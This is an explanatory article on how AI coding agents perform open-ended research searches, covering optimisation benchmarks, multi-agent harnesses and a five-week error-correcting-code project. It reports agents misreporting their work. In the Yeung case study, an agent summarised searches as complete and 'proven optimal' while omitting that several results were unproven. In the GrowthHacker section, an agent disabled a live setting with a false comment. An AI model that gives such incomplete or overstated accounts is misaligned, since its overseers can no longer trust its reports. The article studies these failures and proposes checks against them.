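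In all eleven attempts, the agent began by working out some of the algebraic structure, running brute-force experiments on small cases, and relating two ways of counting the solutions. This took 20% to 30% of its tokens. The attempts then diverged. Six ended with a program, three with a number extrapolated from the small cases, and two with the answer zero, which came from a conceptual mistake.

The three extrapolated numbers were 6.4%, 6.5% and 6.8% too high. These agents had run code on small cases but had not tested the numbers they submitted, so by the definition above they were guessing. The guesses were within half a percentage point of each other, which would have reassured anyone who treated agreement between separate runs as evidence. Naskręcki suspects that all three rely on the same wrong estimate of how many cases satisfy the problem's conditions.

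The only correct answer came from a program. But five other programs gave wrong answers, so writing code was far from sufficient. What set the successful attempt apart was a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation, which no other attempt fully found. The agent could not run its program at full size during the session, so it never saw the number that the program would produce. It called its answer "our best guess". (The benchmark's current harness stops each Python call after 30 seconds, and a similar limit would explain this.)

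Naskręcki also scored each attempt by how many of seven solution steps it found. He reports averages of 3.4 for attempts that submitted code and 0.6 for the others, and concludes that writing code forces more rigorous reasoning. His scores for the individual attempts average 4.0 and 1.0, so the gap remains but the ratio is smaller than he reports. The causation could also be reversed, because an agent that had understood more of the structure had more to program.

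### A language model against a numerical optimiser

An agent can run every candidate and still choose the next one without a systematic method. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models choose by giving them a task where subject knowledge was of little use. The model had 50 trials to find the lowest point of an unknown function. In each trial, it proposed a point after seeing only the limits of the search domain and the points it had already tried, with their values.

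The main comparison was with CMA-ES, a standard numerical optimiser. CMA-ES samples points from a bell-shaped cloud, then moves the cloud towards the better points and adjusts its width and shape. Redko and colleagues write the difference between the two methods as follows:

CMA-ES: xₖ₊₁ = q(θₖ), θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Language model: xₖ₊₁ = q(θ, cₖ), cₖ₊₁ = π(cₖ, xₖ₊₁, yₖ₊₁)

Here x is the point to try and y is the result. For CMA-ES, θ describes the cloud, and the rule U updates it after each result. For the language model, θ is the trained weights, which stay fixed during the run. New results go only into the text c that the harness π passes to the model. The model can therefore receive more information as the run goes on, but the way it processes that information doesn't change.

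Two other methods combine a model with an explicit search procedure. In Centaur, the model can override the points that the optimizer CMA-ES proposes, and CMA-ES learns from the replacements. In tree search, a fixed rule picks an earlier point to build on, balancing good results against neglected regions, and the model proposes several new points from there.

Redko and colleagues measured search-space coverage, the fraction of the domain that the 50 points probe. They also divided the straight-line distance from the first point to the last by the total length of the path. A straight path scores 1, and a random walk of 50 steps scores about 0.14. The table shows averages over gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

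| Problems | Model's wins vs CMA-ES | Model's wins vs Centaur | Coverage: model | Coverage: CMA-ES | Coverage: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random functions | 82 vs 18 | 81 vs 19 | 35% | 45% | 96% |
| 100 physical systems | 40 vs 60 | 33 vs 67 | 22% | 71% | 96% |
| 48 standard tests, two dimensions | 26 vs 22 | 23 vs 25 | 26% | 37% | 83% |
| 48 standard tests, five dimensions | 13 vs 35 | 10 vs 38 | 20% | 41% | 79% |

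The models searched greedily, repeatedly refining the best point so far. Their paths scored 0.53 to 0.68 for straightness, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for CMA-ES. In a separate test, Redko and colleagues gave each model ten random points and asked for five more. The next proposal was always nearest to the best point, even when the prompt told the model to act as a Bayesian optimiser, which deliberately spends some trials on uncertain regions.

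Greedy search works when there are many good low points, as in the random functions, because going downhill from almost anywhere leads to one of them. It fails when the best point is isolated, as in the physical systems. But greedy search doesn't explain every success on the random functions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro won 89 of 100 comparisons there while covering 71% of the domain, more than CMA-ES did. Tree search covered the most of the domain but lost to the plain model on average in all four sets, because it used its trials to explore and rarely followed up a promising region. Redko and colleagues attribute this partly to their own settings.

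The models in this experiment wrote no code, but a coding agent could run CMA-ES itself with a few lines of Python. The result therefore applies to numbers that an agent picks by hand between runs. An agent that keeps adjusting the same few settings would probably do better using an optimiser.

In a second experiment, the models did write code, specifically kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. They tended to use the same generic settings regardless of the input size given in the prompt. When the inputs were unusually small, a conventional automatic tuner beat the language-model agent on roughly 70% of the kernels. With feedback, the share of working kernels generally rose with each iteration in CUDA, a common language for this work, but fell in TVM IR, a rarer one.

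### New strategies early, refinements later

In machine-learning competitions, an agent can change anything from one number to the whole approach, so researchers can compare tuning with structural change more closely. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) used ten competitions from the website Kaggle in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*. They divided each run into episodes, which start with a new plan and end when the agent's code produces a valid score. They limited each run to eight hours and ten episodes.

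Three annotators rated how novel each of 300 episodes was compared with earlier episodes in the same run, from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). Adjusting the learning rate, which sets how much a model changes at each training step, is routine. Switching from a single model to a combination of several scores higher. GPT-5 then rated episodes on the same scale, and its ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.73.

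To measure usefulness, Bhushan and colleagues placed each score between a sample submission and the best human entry:

Impact = (S − S_baseline) / (S_top − S_baseline)

Scores rose over the course of a run while novelty fell. Human competitors showed the same pattern, so the shift from new strategies to refinement is not unique to language models. It may also be sensible, since Bhushan and colleagues found no reliable association between novelty and performance.

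Some of the decline comes from the measure itself, because an agent's second episode has to differ from only one earlier attempt, while its tenth has to differ from nine. One of the two agent frameworks, AIDE, also builds on the highest-scoring program at each step, which favours refinement whatever the model's own tendency.

Bhushan and colleagues also compared the agents' solutions with public human notebooks, between 877 and 3,747 for each competition. The agents' solutions differed more from these notebooks than human medal winners' solutions did, but scored lower. A stuck agent may therefore need a better way to develop its unusual ideas more than it needs more of them.

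### Do long runs settle on one approach?

Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026) report in *SwarmResearch* that long-running coding agents settle quickly on one approach and then spend hours making small edits. The researchers suspect that two features of the usual harness cause this. First, the conversation fills with refinements of the current approach, which makes a fresh start less likely. Second, the agent keeps only one version of its program, saving each improvement and undoing each change that lowers the score. A new approach often starts out worse than a polished old one, so the agent discards it before it can improve.

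Virk and colleagues' main example is speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a small model draft words for the large one to check. The starting program was already 1.68 times as fast as ordinary decoding. Autoresearch, a popular loop in which a single coding agent edits, measures, and keeps or reverts its changes, reached only 1.80 times after about 12 hours. Their harness reached 4.58 times, mostly because one of its agents started over with a program that processed several texts at once.

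Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do much more than tune hyperparameters. Two agents, running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Over 27 days they completed 10,469 experiments with Orze, a tool Li appears to be connected with. Each experiment combined an architecture (how the model is built) with numerical settings such as the learning rate.

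Li's main evidence is an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores into differences between architectures and differences within them. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation. On a second collision dataset, it accounted for 75%, and a different architecture performed best.

These percentages show that the choice of architecture mattered for the score, but not how often the agents changed it. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments with one architecture, scoring around 0.55, and 1,000 with another, scoring around 0.90. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.01, architecture explains 99.7% of the variation, even though the agent changed architecture only once and spent the rest of its time tuning.

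Most of the candidates in Li's project came from tuning. The agents went through 1,683 research cycles and proposed three to five basic configurations in each. An automatic program then varied the numbers in the promising ones. The agents' own proposals made up at most 20% of the 42,042 total candidates. Only a quarter of the candidates ran, and the analysis of architecture uses the 1,337 experiments with complete records, so the share of agents' proposals in the final data could be different.

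Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965, where 1 is perfect. However, Li started counting the agents' experiments only after a series of bug fixes. By then the agents had completed more than 7,000 others and had probably learned from them, whereas random search started from nothing. Random search's best results also used V-JEPA 2, the same video-processing component that the agents had settled on.

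The agents found a good architecture, V-JEPA 2, and used it more and more as the project went on. All of the top 100 experiments used it. This pattern fits the claim in *SwarmResearch* better than you would expect from Li's title.

The tasks also differ in how much work a structural change takes. Li's agents chose from a prepared menu of six video components, five ways of handling time and four ways of combining the results, which gives 120 architectures. To switch, an agent only had to change an entry in a configuration file, whereas the agents in *SwarmResearch* had to rewrite a program and get it working again. Agents may well be more willing to try new structures when they can pick them from a menu than when they have to build them.

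Virk and colleagues counted the lines of code changed in each attempt. Their harness changed 3.2 times as many lines as CORAL, a system in which several agents share a memory, and 1.7 times as many as EvoX, an evolutionary system. Line counts are closer to the question than Li's percentages but still indirect, since an agent can rewrite hundreds of lines and keep the same method, or switch methods by calling a different solver in one line. The comparison with EvoX is also uneven, because EvoX saves only the programs that improved on their predecessors. Labelling every attempt in order, as Bhushan and colleagues did, would be a better test.

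### Asking for tuning or for structural change

An agent that tunes too much could be told to do something else. Wu, Herlihy and colleagues (2026), in *GrowthHacker*, tried this on 18 notebooks of code for off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how a new decision rule would perform. A company might use it to judge a new way of recommending products before trying it on customers. One prompt told the agent to modify numerical settings, and the other asked for "algorithmic and structural optimizations". Gemini 2.5 Flash ran once on each notebook with each prompt.

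The better prompt varied by notebook and task. In one notebook, the structural prompt cut the error of one estimation method by 77.6%, while the tuning prompt left it unchanged. In another, tuning cut the same method's error by 62.4% and the structural prompt cut it by 37.3%. On one advertising task, structural changes raised 15 of 17 estimates because the agent had changed a calculation that many of the methods shared, while tuning raised four. On a related task, tuning raised six estimates and structural changes raised none.

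In the advertising tasks, a higher estimate counted as an improvement, so a change that merely inflated the estimate would have counted too. Wu and colleagues banned structural reorganisation of the code under both prompts to keep it compatible with the libraries it used, so the "structural" prompt tested only modest changes.

Agents broke the code more often when they could edit it freely, which was a practical reason for caution. One agent disabled a setting, commenting that it was "not used in this section". The setting was in use, and disabling it raised one method's error by 177%, but the program still ran without an error message.

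The harness also made systematic search difficult because it did not show the agents the results of earlier iterations. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting approach as "shooting in the dark", but when they had tried including the history, the models became confused and failed more often. A random search over the same settings cut one error by 83.6%, compared with 20.5% to 35.7% for the four agent set-ups. But random search produced no valid result in eight of the 18 notebooks, whereas the agent set-ups completed at least 89.5% of their runs. Much of the agents' advantage here came from avoiding settings that would crash the program.

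### Keeping several approaches alive

Another remedy is to take some decisions away from the model. In evolutionary program search, a fixed outer program stores candidate programs and their scores. It picks one or more programs as parents and prompts a language model to write a changed version. An evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the outer program decides whether to keep it. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times. A mistake in the evaluator can misdirect the whole search, since the scores determine which programs are kept.

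Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) made this method well known. FunSearch produced new results in extremal combinatorics, the study of how large or small a structure can be under given rules, and AlphaEvolve produced new results in matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve chooses parents with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which groups programs by their features and keeps the best in each group. It can therefore keep a program that works differently from the others even if its score is mediocre, whereas a harness that keeps only the best version would delete it.

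The model in such a system usually just receives a few programs and writes another. It can't decide to run a test or abandon a line of work. Virk and colleagues wanted to let agents make these decisions while keeping the variety of evolutionary search. In *SwarmResearch*, a "Shepherd" agent starts search agents and gives each its own copy of a program to work on. Some, called explorers, start with an empty conversation so that earlier work doesn't influence them. Others, called optimisers, inherit a previous agent's conversation and refine its solution. The Shepherd reads summaries of all the results and decides which programs to develop, but its instructions forbid it to suggest specific ideas.

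Virk and colleagues compared this design with EvoX and CORAL on 15 tasks in mathematics, computer systems and competitive programming. All three used Claude Opus 4.6. They report 13 wins and a tie against EvoX in the text, but their results table shows 12 wins, one tie and two losses. Against CORAL, the design had 10 wins, two ties and three losses, and some of the score differences are tiny. In circle packing, for example, the scores were 2.635996 and 2.635985.

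*SwarmResearch* and CORAL each had $50 per task, while EvoX stopped after 100 iterations, at an average cost of $23.50. Each system ran only once per task because running all three on every task cost about $1,700, so only the larger margins are informative. EvoX also seems to work better with OpenAI's models, so its ranking might change with a different model.

A smaller experiment, with three runs per task, gives better evidence about how to divide a budget. Virk and colleagues split 60 attempts between parallel agents and successive rounds of improvement. They tried five fixed plans, ranging from 5 agents for 12 rounds to 30 agents for 2 rounds, and took the best plan for each task. They then let an orchestrator, a simplified version of the Shepherd, decide which programs to develop as the search went on.

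| Task | Best fixed plan (agents × rounds) | Score of that plan | Score with orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 5 × 12 | 1.4649 | 1.4652 |
| Signal processing (higher is better) | 15 × 4 | 0.6369 | 0.6787 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 20 × 3 | 2.244 | 2.294 |
| Cloudcast (lower is better) | 10 × 6 | 714.3 | 672.3 |
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 20 × 3 | 3,775 | 4,049 |

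On four of the five tasks, the best fixed plan had more agents than rounds, which supports the claim that long runs get stuck near their starting point. The widest plan, with 30 agents, was never the best, so new approaches also need time to develop. The orchestrator did better than the best fixed plan on four tasks and added only 7.7% to the output tokens. It was a stronger model than the agents it directed, but it could only choose which program to build on, so it contributed no ideas of its own.

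The headline comparison for speculative decoding doesn't reflect the winning system's extra search time or its program's lower accuracy. Before the 11-hour search that reached 4.58, Virk and colleagues ran another 11-hour search to analyse the problem, so their system had nearly twice as long as its competitors. Their faster program answered 60.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 65.8% for both ordinary decoding and Autoresearch's slower program. Accuracy fell mainly because more answers ran into a length limit.

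Broad search also has a drawback when the first approach is already good. CORAL won a systems task and a programming contest task by refining a strong solution while *SwarmResearch* used part of its budget on other approaches. The Shepherd is supposed to keep agents from converging on one solution, but with minimal instructions it gradually concentrated them on the leading one and told them which ideas to pursue. Virk and colleagues had to write detailed prompts to prevent this.

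Even then, most of the approaches were variations on known ones, and the more original ideas in the decoding project performed poorly. One agent tried a new rule for accepting drafted words and attributed a faster run to a higher acceptance rate. Virk and colleagues collected the acceptance data, repeated the test with more seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), and found no support for that explanation.

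## A five-week search for error-correcting codes and its wrong conclusions

In a search that lasts for weeks, an agent's next steps depend partly on the conclusions recorded as settled in earlier sessions. The records of Yeung's five-week project on the barcode problem in 2026 show how this can go wrong. Yeung chose the problem, set the checking rules and redirected the agent between sessions. Claude Opus 5 wrote the code, chose methods within those rules and interpreted the results.

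The project found a set of 120 six-letter words that are all at least three edits apart, where the previous record was 114, and improved twelve other records. The agent also recorded three wrong conclusions, each of which discouraged further searching where a better set existed.

### Searching only for symmetric codes

The full graph for length 6 has 4,096 words and 392,358 conflicts, and ReduMIS, a strong conventional solver, found no set larger than 113 words in it. The agent made the problem smaller by looking only for sets with a chosen symmetry, a technique that dates from the 1970s.

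Renaming the letters the same way in two words doesn't change the edit distance between them, and neither does reversing both words. There are 24 ways to rename four letters, counting the one that changes nothing, and each can be used with or without reversal, which gives 48 symmetries. The searcher picks some of these symmetries and considers only the sets of words that they leave unchanged.

The choice that led to 120 consists of three double swaps: 0 with 1 and 2 with 3; 0 with 2 and 1 with 3; and 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. They turn the word 000323 into 111232, 222101 and 333010. A set with this symmetry must contain all four words or none, so a program can treat the four as a single item, called an orbit. The length-3 solution 000, 111, 222, 333 is also an orbit.

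The 4,096 words form 1,024 orbits of four. Three of these are unusable because they contain words that are too close together. For example, 010101 and 101010 belong to the same orbit, but deleting the first letter of 010101 and adding a 0 at the end gives 101010, so they are only two edits apart. The orbits of 020202 and 030303 fail in the same way. The task is now to choose as many of the remaining 1,021 orbits as possible with no conflicts between them. Thirty orbits make a set of 120 words.

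Any set found this way is a valid answer to the original problem. But the best set may not have the chosen symmetry, so failing to find a better set with that symmetry doesn't rule out better ones with other symmetries or none. There are 33 essentially different choices of symmetry at length 6. In three of them, including the double swaps, every usable orbit has four words, so set sizes are multiples of four and the next possible size after 116 is 120.

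Yeung credits the agent with proposing the technique, but his published rules list it second, after brute force. He rewrote the rules during the project and can't tell whether that entry came before the agent first used the technique.

### From 114 to 120

The agent mainly used local search, which starts with a valid set and makes small changes, such as removing one orbit and adding two. Yeung compared three programs on the full graph and on the orbits.

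| Program | Best result on all 4,096 words | Best result on orbits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first local search | 111 | 116 |
| ReduMIS | 113 | 116 |
| Stronger local search | 114 | 120 |

All three programs did better on the orbits. The first local search reached 116 on them in under nine minutes of processor time, compared with three hours to reach 111 without them. Only the stronger program reached 120, and it did so only on the orbits.

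The stronger program came from a separate agent session that was auditing the project's files and shared no context with the main one. The session wrote its own version of a local search method published in 2012, and two of the program's six runs reached 120. The main agent's program already used the same basic moves, and Yeung did not isolate what made the difference. A later rewrite of the stronger method in C ran about a thousand times as many steps per second as the agent's original Python program. Twelve of the thirteen records date from the last two days of the project, after this program and a faster way of building the orbit graphs were in place.

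Yeung took the earlier records from Brock University's *A Table of Bounds on Optimal Fixed-Length Quaternary Edit-Metric Codes*. For length 6 and distance 3, the table's history lists records of 108 words in 2008, 111 in 2010 and 114 in 2012. The published range below runs from the size of the best known set to the proven upper limit. The last column counts the independent runs, each with its own seed, that reached the new value.

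| Length | Minimum distance | Published range | New record | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 114–176 | 120 | 8 of 96, 1 minute each |
| 7 | 3 | 356–614 | 364 | 2 of 26, 2 minutes |
| 8 | 3 | 1,132–2,340 | 1,148 | 1 of 20, 10 minutes |
| 9 | 3 | 3,451–9,360 | 3,760 | 2 of 7, 15–30 minutes |
| 6 | 4 | 28–32 | 30 | 3 of 3, 26 seconds |
| 7 | 4 | 65–128 | 72 | 11 of 11, 1–2 minutes |
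| 8 | 4 | 176–512 | 200 | 2 of 24, 10 minutes |
| 9 | 4 | 495–2,048 | 520 | 4 of 10, 15 minutes |
| 7 | 5 | 18–24 | 20 | 13 of 13, 0.5–1 minute |
| 8 | 5 | 38–96 | 44 | 2 of 10, 10 minutes |
| 9 | 5 | 97–384 | 100 | 4 of 4, 15 minutes |
| 8 | 6 | 14–32 | 16 | 8 of 8, 5–10 minutes |
| 9 | 6 | 27–128 | 32 | 2 of 2, 10 minutes |

The gain at length 9 and distance 3 is 43 words rather than 309, because *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025; revised June 2026) reports a set of 3,717 words found by ReduMIS. Yeung's set of 3,760 words also came from ReduMIS, but in runs of at most half an hour on the orbits, while Weindel and Heckel ran it for up to 24 hours on the full graph. This is good evidence that much of the gain comes from using the symmetry.

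Yeung also describes their 113 at length 6 as the result of a search guided by a language model, but it too came from ReduMIS. The function their language model wrote gives 101.

Some of the new records will probably be beaten. Only one run in 20 reached 1,148, which suggests nobody has searched that case thoroughly. Even a value that every run reaches may not be the maximum, since the separate session's program reached 116 on every run at length 6. For four of the records (30, 20, 16 and 32), an exact solver reported that no larger set exists with the same symmetry, but nobody has checked those reports with a proof. No search reached 124 at length 6, and the upper limit is well above that, at 176.

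### A summary that left out "unproven"

Three weeks before the project's first record, a set of 116 words, the agent ran a series of searches, each with a different choice of symmetry. It summarized the result as "best invariant code 112, proven optimal in the A₄ class", where A₄ is a particular collection of twelve letter renamings. It also described the searches as covering all subgroups, meaning every possible choice of symmetry.

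The figure for A₄ was right. A later session confirmed it with a proof that a separate program checked. The claim to have covered everything was wrong, for four reasons:

- The program handled letter renaming and reversal separately, so it could not express a symmetry that swaps letters and reverses the word in a single step. It reached only 22 of the 33 choices, and one of the 116-word sets found later has a symmetry it missed.
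- A size limit skipped 15 of the 60 cases that the program could express.
- In some of the remaining cases, an optimisation solver ran out of time and returned an unproven result.
- The summary did not mention that these results were unproven.

The size limit was especially harmful because it excluded the cases that require the least symmetry, which allow the most sets. A₄ includes the three double swaps, so any set with A₄ symmetry also has double-swap symmetry, but many sets with double-swap symmetry lack the rest of A₄. Proving that 112 is the maximum for A₄ therefore doesn't rule out larger sets with double-swap symmetry, and the 120 was found among those.

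The results file contained the missing information. For three of the cases, the solver had returned 100, 92 and 8, and a field marked each value as not proven optimal. These cases were the same problem with the letters renamed, so they had to have the same maximum, now known to be at least 120. Anyone who opened the file could have seen that something was wrong, but human collaborators and the next agent session read the summary instead.

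### Four runs read as a ceiling

A later sweep, which covered 30 of the 33 choices of symmetry with four 128-second runs each, produced the 116. Two of the three choices with orbits of exactly four words gave 116. The third, the double swaps, gave 112 in all four runs, and the agent recorded 112 as the maximum for that choice. The number matched the proven figure for A₄, which may have made it look more final than it was.

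The project reran the same program on the double swaps ten times, for ten minutes each, and five of the runs reached 116. The maximum recorded from the program's earlier runs was therefore too low. If each of the four original runs had also had a 50% chance of reaching 116, all four would have missed it only about 6% of the time, so the 128-second limit was probably part of the problem, along with the small number of runs.

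Even the stronger program would often miss 120 in four tries. It reached 120 in 8 of 96 one-minute runs, a rate of 1 in 12. If the runs are independent, the chance that all four miss is

(1 − 1/12)⁴ = (11/12)⁴ ≈ 0.71

so four runs of a program that can find the answer would fail to find it about 71% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of runs n must satisfy

(11/12)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

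n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(11/12) ≈ 34.4

which means 35 runs. The rate of 1 in 12 is itself an estimate. With 8 successes in 96 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, and the number of runs needed could then be as low as 18 or as high as 74.

An agent doing this for a new problem wouldn't know the success rate in advance, but it can calculate which rates its failures rule out. Four failures in four runs rule out only success rates above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

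More runs would not have helped the original sweep, because the first local search never reached 120 at any budget Yeung tried. The 71% figure applies only to the stronger program. The agent could not tell from its own data whether its program needed more attempts or could not reach 120 at all, because either would produce the same four disappointing results.

Longer runs did not help the stronger program either. All 15 ten-minute runs stopped at 116, while 4 of 30 one-minute runs on the double swaps reached 120. If one ten-minute run were as good as ten one-minute runs, it would reach 120 more than half the time, and 15 failures in a row would be almost impossible. The ten-minute runs were spread over the three choices of symmetry, which may not be equally hard, but all three contain a set of 120. Runs seem to head towards either 116 or 120 early on and not switch later.

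Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, describe the same behaviour in search programs that don't use language models. One of their example programs levels off at a success rate of about 9%, however long it runs. Restarting it every 57 steps makes it about 24% faster than another program that would otherwise overtake it. They recommend running a randomised program many times on a single problem and recording how the chance of success grows with time, because comparing programs at a single time limit can be misleading.

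### "The method did not transfer"

For length 7 and distance 3, the published record was a code with 356 words. The agent applied the same method, again to 30 of the 33 choices of symmetry, and its best result was 355. It wrote in the project notes that "the method did not transfer". It later limited this conclusion to its search rather than the problem itself, because the same program had already fallen short at length 6.

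That caution was justified. On the same orbit graphs, the C program found a set of 358 words in both of its first ten-minute runs. It found 359 with a different symmetry, which requires only that the set stay the same when every word is reversed. The larger set consists of 164 pairs of words that are each other's reversal and 31 palindromes.

Then three fifteen-minute runs with the symmetry that had given 358 all returned 355. If these had been the new program's first runs, the agent might well have taken them as confirming its original note. Another 26 two-minute runs gave results from 355 to 364, and two of them reached 364, the current record.

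### Why checking the codes did not help

Yeung's rules focused on the final sets of words, which a verifier can check very well. The sets of 112 and 355 words were valid, but the claims that nothing larger existed or that more searching was pointless were wrong. Such claims don't include a set of words for a verifier to check.

Such a claim can sometimes be proved, as with A₄, where strong symmetry leaves a small problem. More often, the solvers that could produce a proof ran out of time. On a related problem with known solutions, one solver stopped without an answer after 462 seconds in one case and 389 in another. In Yeung's project, local search or ReduMIS built every record set, and formal solvers produced every checked proof.

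The project also did not fully follow its own rules. The verifier that works directly from the definition did not cover this family of problems until ten days after the 116 result. Covering it earlier would have changed nothing here, because a correct verifier accepts a valid set of 112 words whether or not a set of 120 exists.

The errors lasted because new sessions inherited earlier conclusions without the evidence behind them. Once a case was noted as exhausted, later work went to other cases and so produced no evidence against the note. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the general risk that an old summary overrides fresh evidence. It classifies 435 works on agents that carry information between sessions and finds much more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to correcting it.

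### Checks on the search itself

Yeung proposes three remedies, all aimed at the search and its records. One is to include a calibration case in every batch of searches, a problem with a good answer already known from elsewhere. His calibration case was the full length-6 problem without any symmetry, for which ReduMIS had found 113.

| Sweep | Processor time | Best result on new cases | Result on the calibration case |
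|---|---|---|---|
| Original local search | 6 minutes | 100 | 99 |
| Repaired local search | 60 minutes | 112 | 110 |
| Later sweep, same program | 20 minutes | 116 | 109 |

The calibration check exposed a weakness in the original program. A sweep over 15 unexamined cases had returned a believable spread of values up to 100, but on the calibration case the program found only 99 words where 113 were possible. The sweep results reflected this weakness, so the project discarded them.

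If the project had set a fixed pass mark of 110, the score at which it had come to trust the repaired program, it would later have thrown out the sweep that found the 116. Yeung therefore compares each result with what the same program usually achieves in a similar amount of time. The repaired program scored 109 with 6, 15 or 20 minutes of processor time and 110 with 60, so a score of 109 in 20 minutes is normal and a score of 99 in 6 minutes is ten too low. This baseline has only four points, and two of them use the same settings as the sweeps they are used to judge.

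The sweep that recorded 112 for the double swaps had passed its calibration case, so the check missed the error that mattered most for the 120. Yeung concludes that calibration can detect a broken program but not one with too small a budget. This is partly because ten times as much processor time added only one word on the calibration case, so the score there was a poor guide to whether a harder case needed more time.

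An easier check needs no known answer. Finding the largest set that is unchanged by swapping 0 and 1 is equivalent to finding the largest set that is unchanged by swapping 2 and 3, because renaming the letters turns one problem into the other. Equivalent problems must have the same maximum. The original program returned 88, 87, 86, 84, 88 and 83 on six equivalent problems, so at least the four results below 88 were too low. The same comparison would have exposed the problem with the 100, 92 and 8 in the early summary.

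Agreement between equivalent problems is weaker evidence, because a program can get stuck at the same value every time. The check also could not have worked on the double swaps. Any renaming of the letters gives the same three double swaps, so there is no equivalent case to compare.

As a third remedy, which would have applied to all three errors, Yeung suggests rechecking settled conclusions on a schedule and recording an unproven solver result as "unknown" instead of as a value. His rules contained nothing like this until 7 September. But a recheck helps only if it does something differently. Repeating the first local search on the double swaps could have corrected 112 to 116, but reaching 120 took a different program. The project's first repair of its list of symmetries covered only 30 of the 33, and separate review sessions caught the omission.

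Yeung did not run a project with these remedies and compare it with one without them, and he says plainly that they are untested.

### The same errors in other searches

A related project recorded its results more carefully but had some of the same problems. Dzoba (2026), in *New lower bounds for binary constant-weight codes from prescribed-automorphism search*, used Claude and OpenAI's agent Codex to search for sets of words made of 0s and 1s in which every word has the same number of 1s. The agents used the same symmetry technique and raised eight records.

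Dzoba's tables separate searches that ran out of time from those that finished and so found the maximum for a given symmetry. One finished search at length 28 found a maximum of 18,642 words for a collection of 2,106 symmetries. Dzoba states that such a maximum is valid only for that collection. Within a week, Claude had searched for sets with only half of those symmetries and found one with 19,110 words. Yeung's project had not distinguished results for one symmetry from results for all of them, which helped to hide a record for three weeks.

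But careful labels apply only to searches that someone ran. The program that made Dzoba's list of searches left out every table entry with no published upper limit, so the first round skipped several cases at length 29. In the second round, the first two-minute run on one of those cases beat the existing record. Codex also found that an array in the solver was too small, which made some early negative results worthless. In another case, two runs stopped at 24,219 words, while a longer run with a different seed reached 24,804.

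Lysenstøen (2026), in *New lower bounds for binary constant-weight codes*, reports a similar false ceiling. His earlier programs had repeatedly stalled near 660 words on one part of a construction, and a stronger solver then reached 796. He writes that the cap was "an artifact of search strength, not of structure". Each numerical claim in his paper is exact, sourced, or "measured". A "measured" value is one where repeated searches levelled off without a proof. He also tests part of his software on a problem whose maximum is known to be 133. The software must get back to 133 after one word is removed from the best set, and it must prove that the full set cannot be improved. This test is stricter than Yeung's calibration case, whose true maximum is unknown.

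People made mistakes in this field long before language models. Lysenstøen notes that a 1990 table gave 144 for the case where the best known value is now 133. For many entries in such tables, including the records that Yeung's project beat, no one ever published the codewords. Some of those records could therefore be wrong too, and they may have stood so long partly because few people had tried to improve them. Yeung claims that the agent wrote conclusions faster than its supervisor reread the logs, not that dropping a solver's status or running too few seeds is unique to language models.

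That is plausible, but one project with one supervisor and one family of problems can't show how often it happens. Yeung reports that all three negative conclusions that had cut off further searching turned out to be wrong when the project tried again with a larger budget. Nobody counted the agent's intermediate conclusions as it wrote them, so those three could be out of five or out of five hundred. Other conclusions held up, such as the absence of a 124 at length 6, but only in the sense that nobody has found one. The project also kept its overturned conclusions visible, whereas a wrong conclusion that no one retested would look correct.

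It is equally hard to say how much the agent contributed to the records. The symmetry technique and the local search method are both older than language models, and Yeung did not compare the agent with a person using the same tools. He has released the codes, the verifiers, the faulty sweep and the run records so others can check the account, but the agent wrote most of the logs that the account is based on.

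## Studies of agents whose own tests passed and whose code was wrong

Yeung's verifiers correctly accepted the sets of 112 and 355 words, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them. A more basic failure is a self-check that passes incorrect code. Hamdi and colleagues examined this failure in finite element programming.

Finite element code calculates how each small piece of a structure, called an element, resists deformation, and combines the results into equations whose solution describes how the whole structure moves. The 17 tasks cover metal that deforms permanently, bending plates, rubber-like materials, surfaces that pull apart, vibrating solids, and groundwork such as dividing a disc into triangles. Each task requires one Python function and specifies the formulas, data layout and solver settings.

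These tasks are specified computations, not open searches, so applying the results to search problems is an inference. That inference is most plausible for parts of a search that resemble them, such as writing a distance function or a verifier from a written definition.

### Gains and losses from running code

Fifteen models first attempted each task five times in single-pass trials, writing one response without being able to run code. Success rates ranged from 32.9% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. Difficulty depended heavily on how much code the task supplied. In the plate-bending task, models succeeded in 73 of 75 trials when the prompt included all five helper functions and in 6 of 75 when it included none. The main obstacle was the Specht triangle, an element for thin plates. In a separate task, models had to write its shape functions, the formulas that give the displacement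 inside an element from values at its corners. They succeeded in only 4 of 75 trials.

Six of the models then ran as agents in the SimpleAgent and OpenHands harnesses, again with five trials per task.

| | Success rate: single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands | Pass^3: single pass | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 85.9% | 84.7% | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
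| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 75.3% | 82.4% | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 72.9% | 52.9% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 57.6% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 57.6% | 56.5% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
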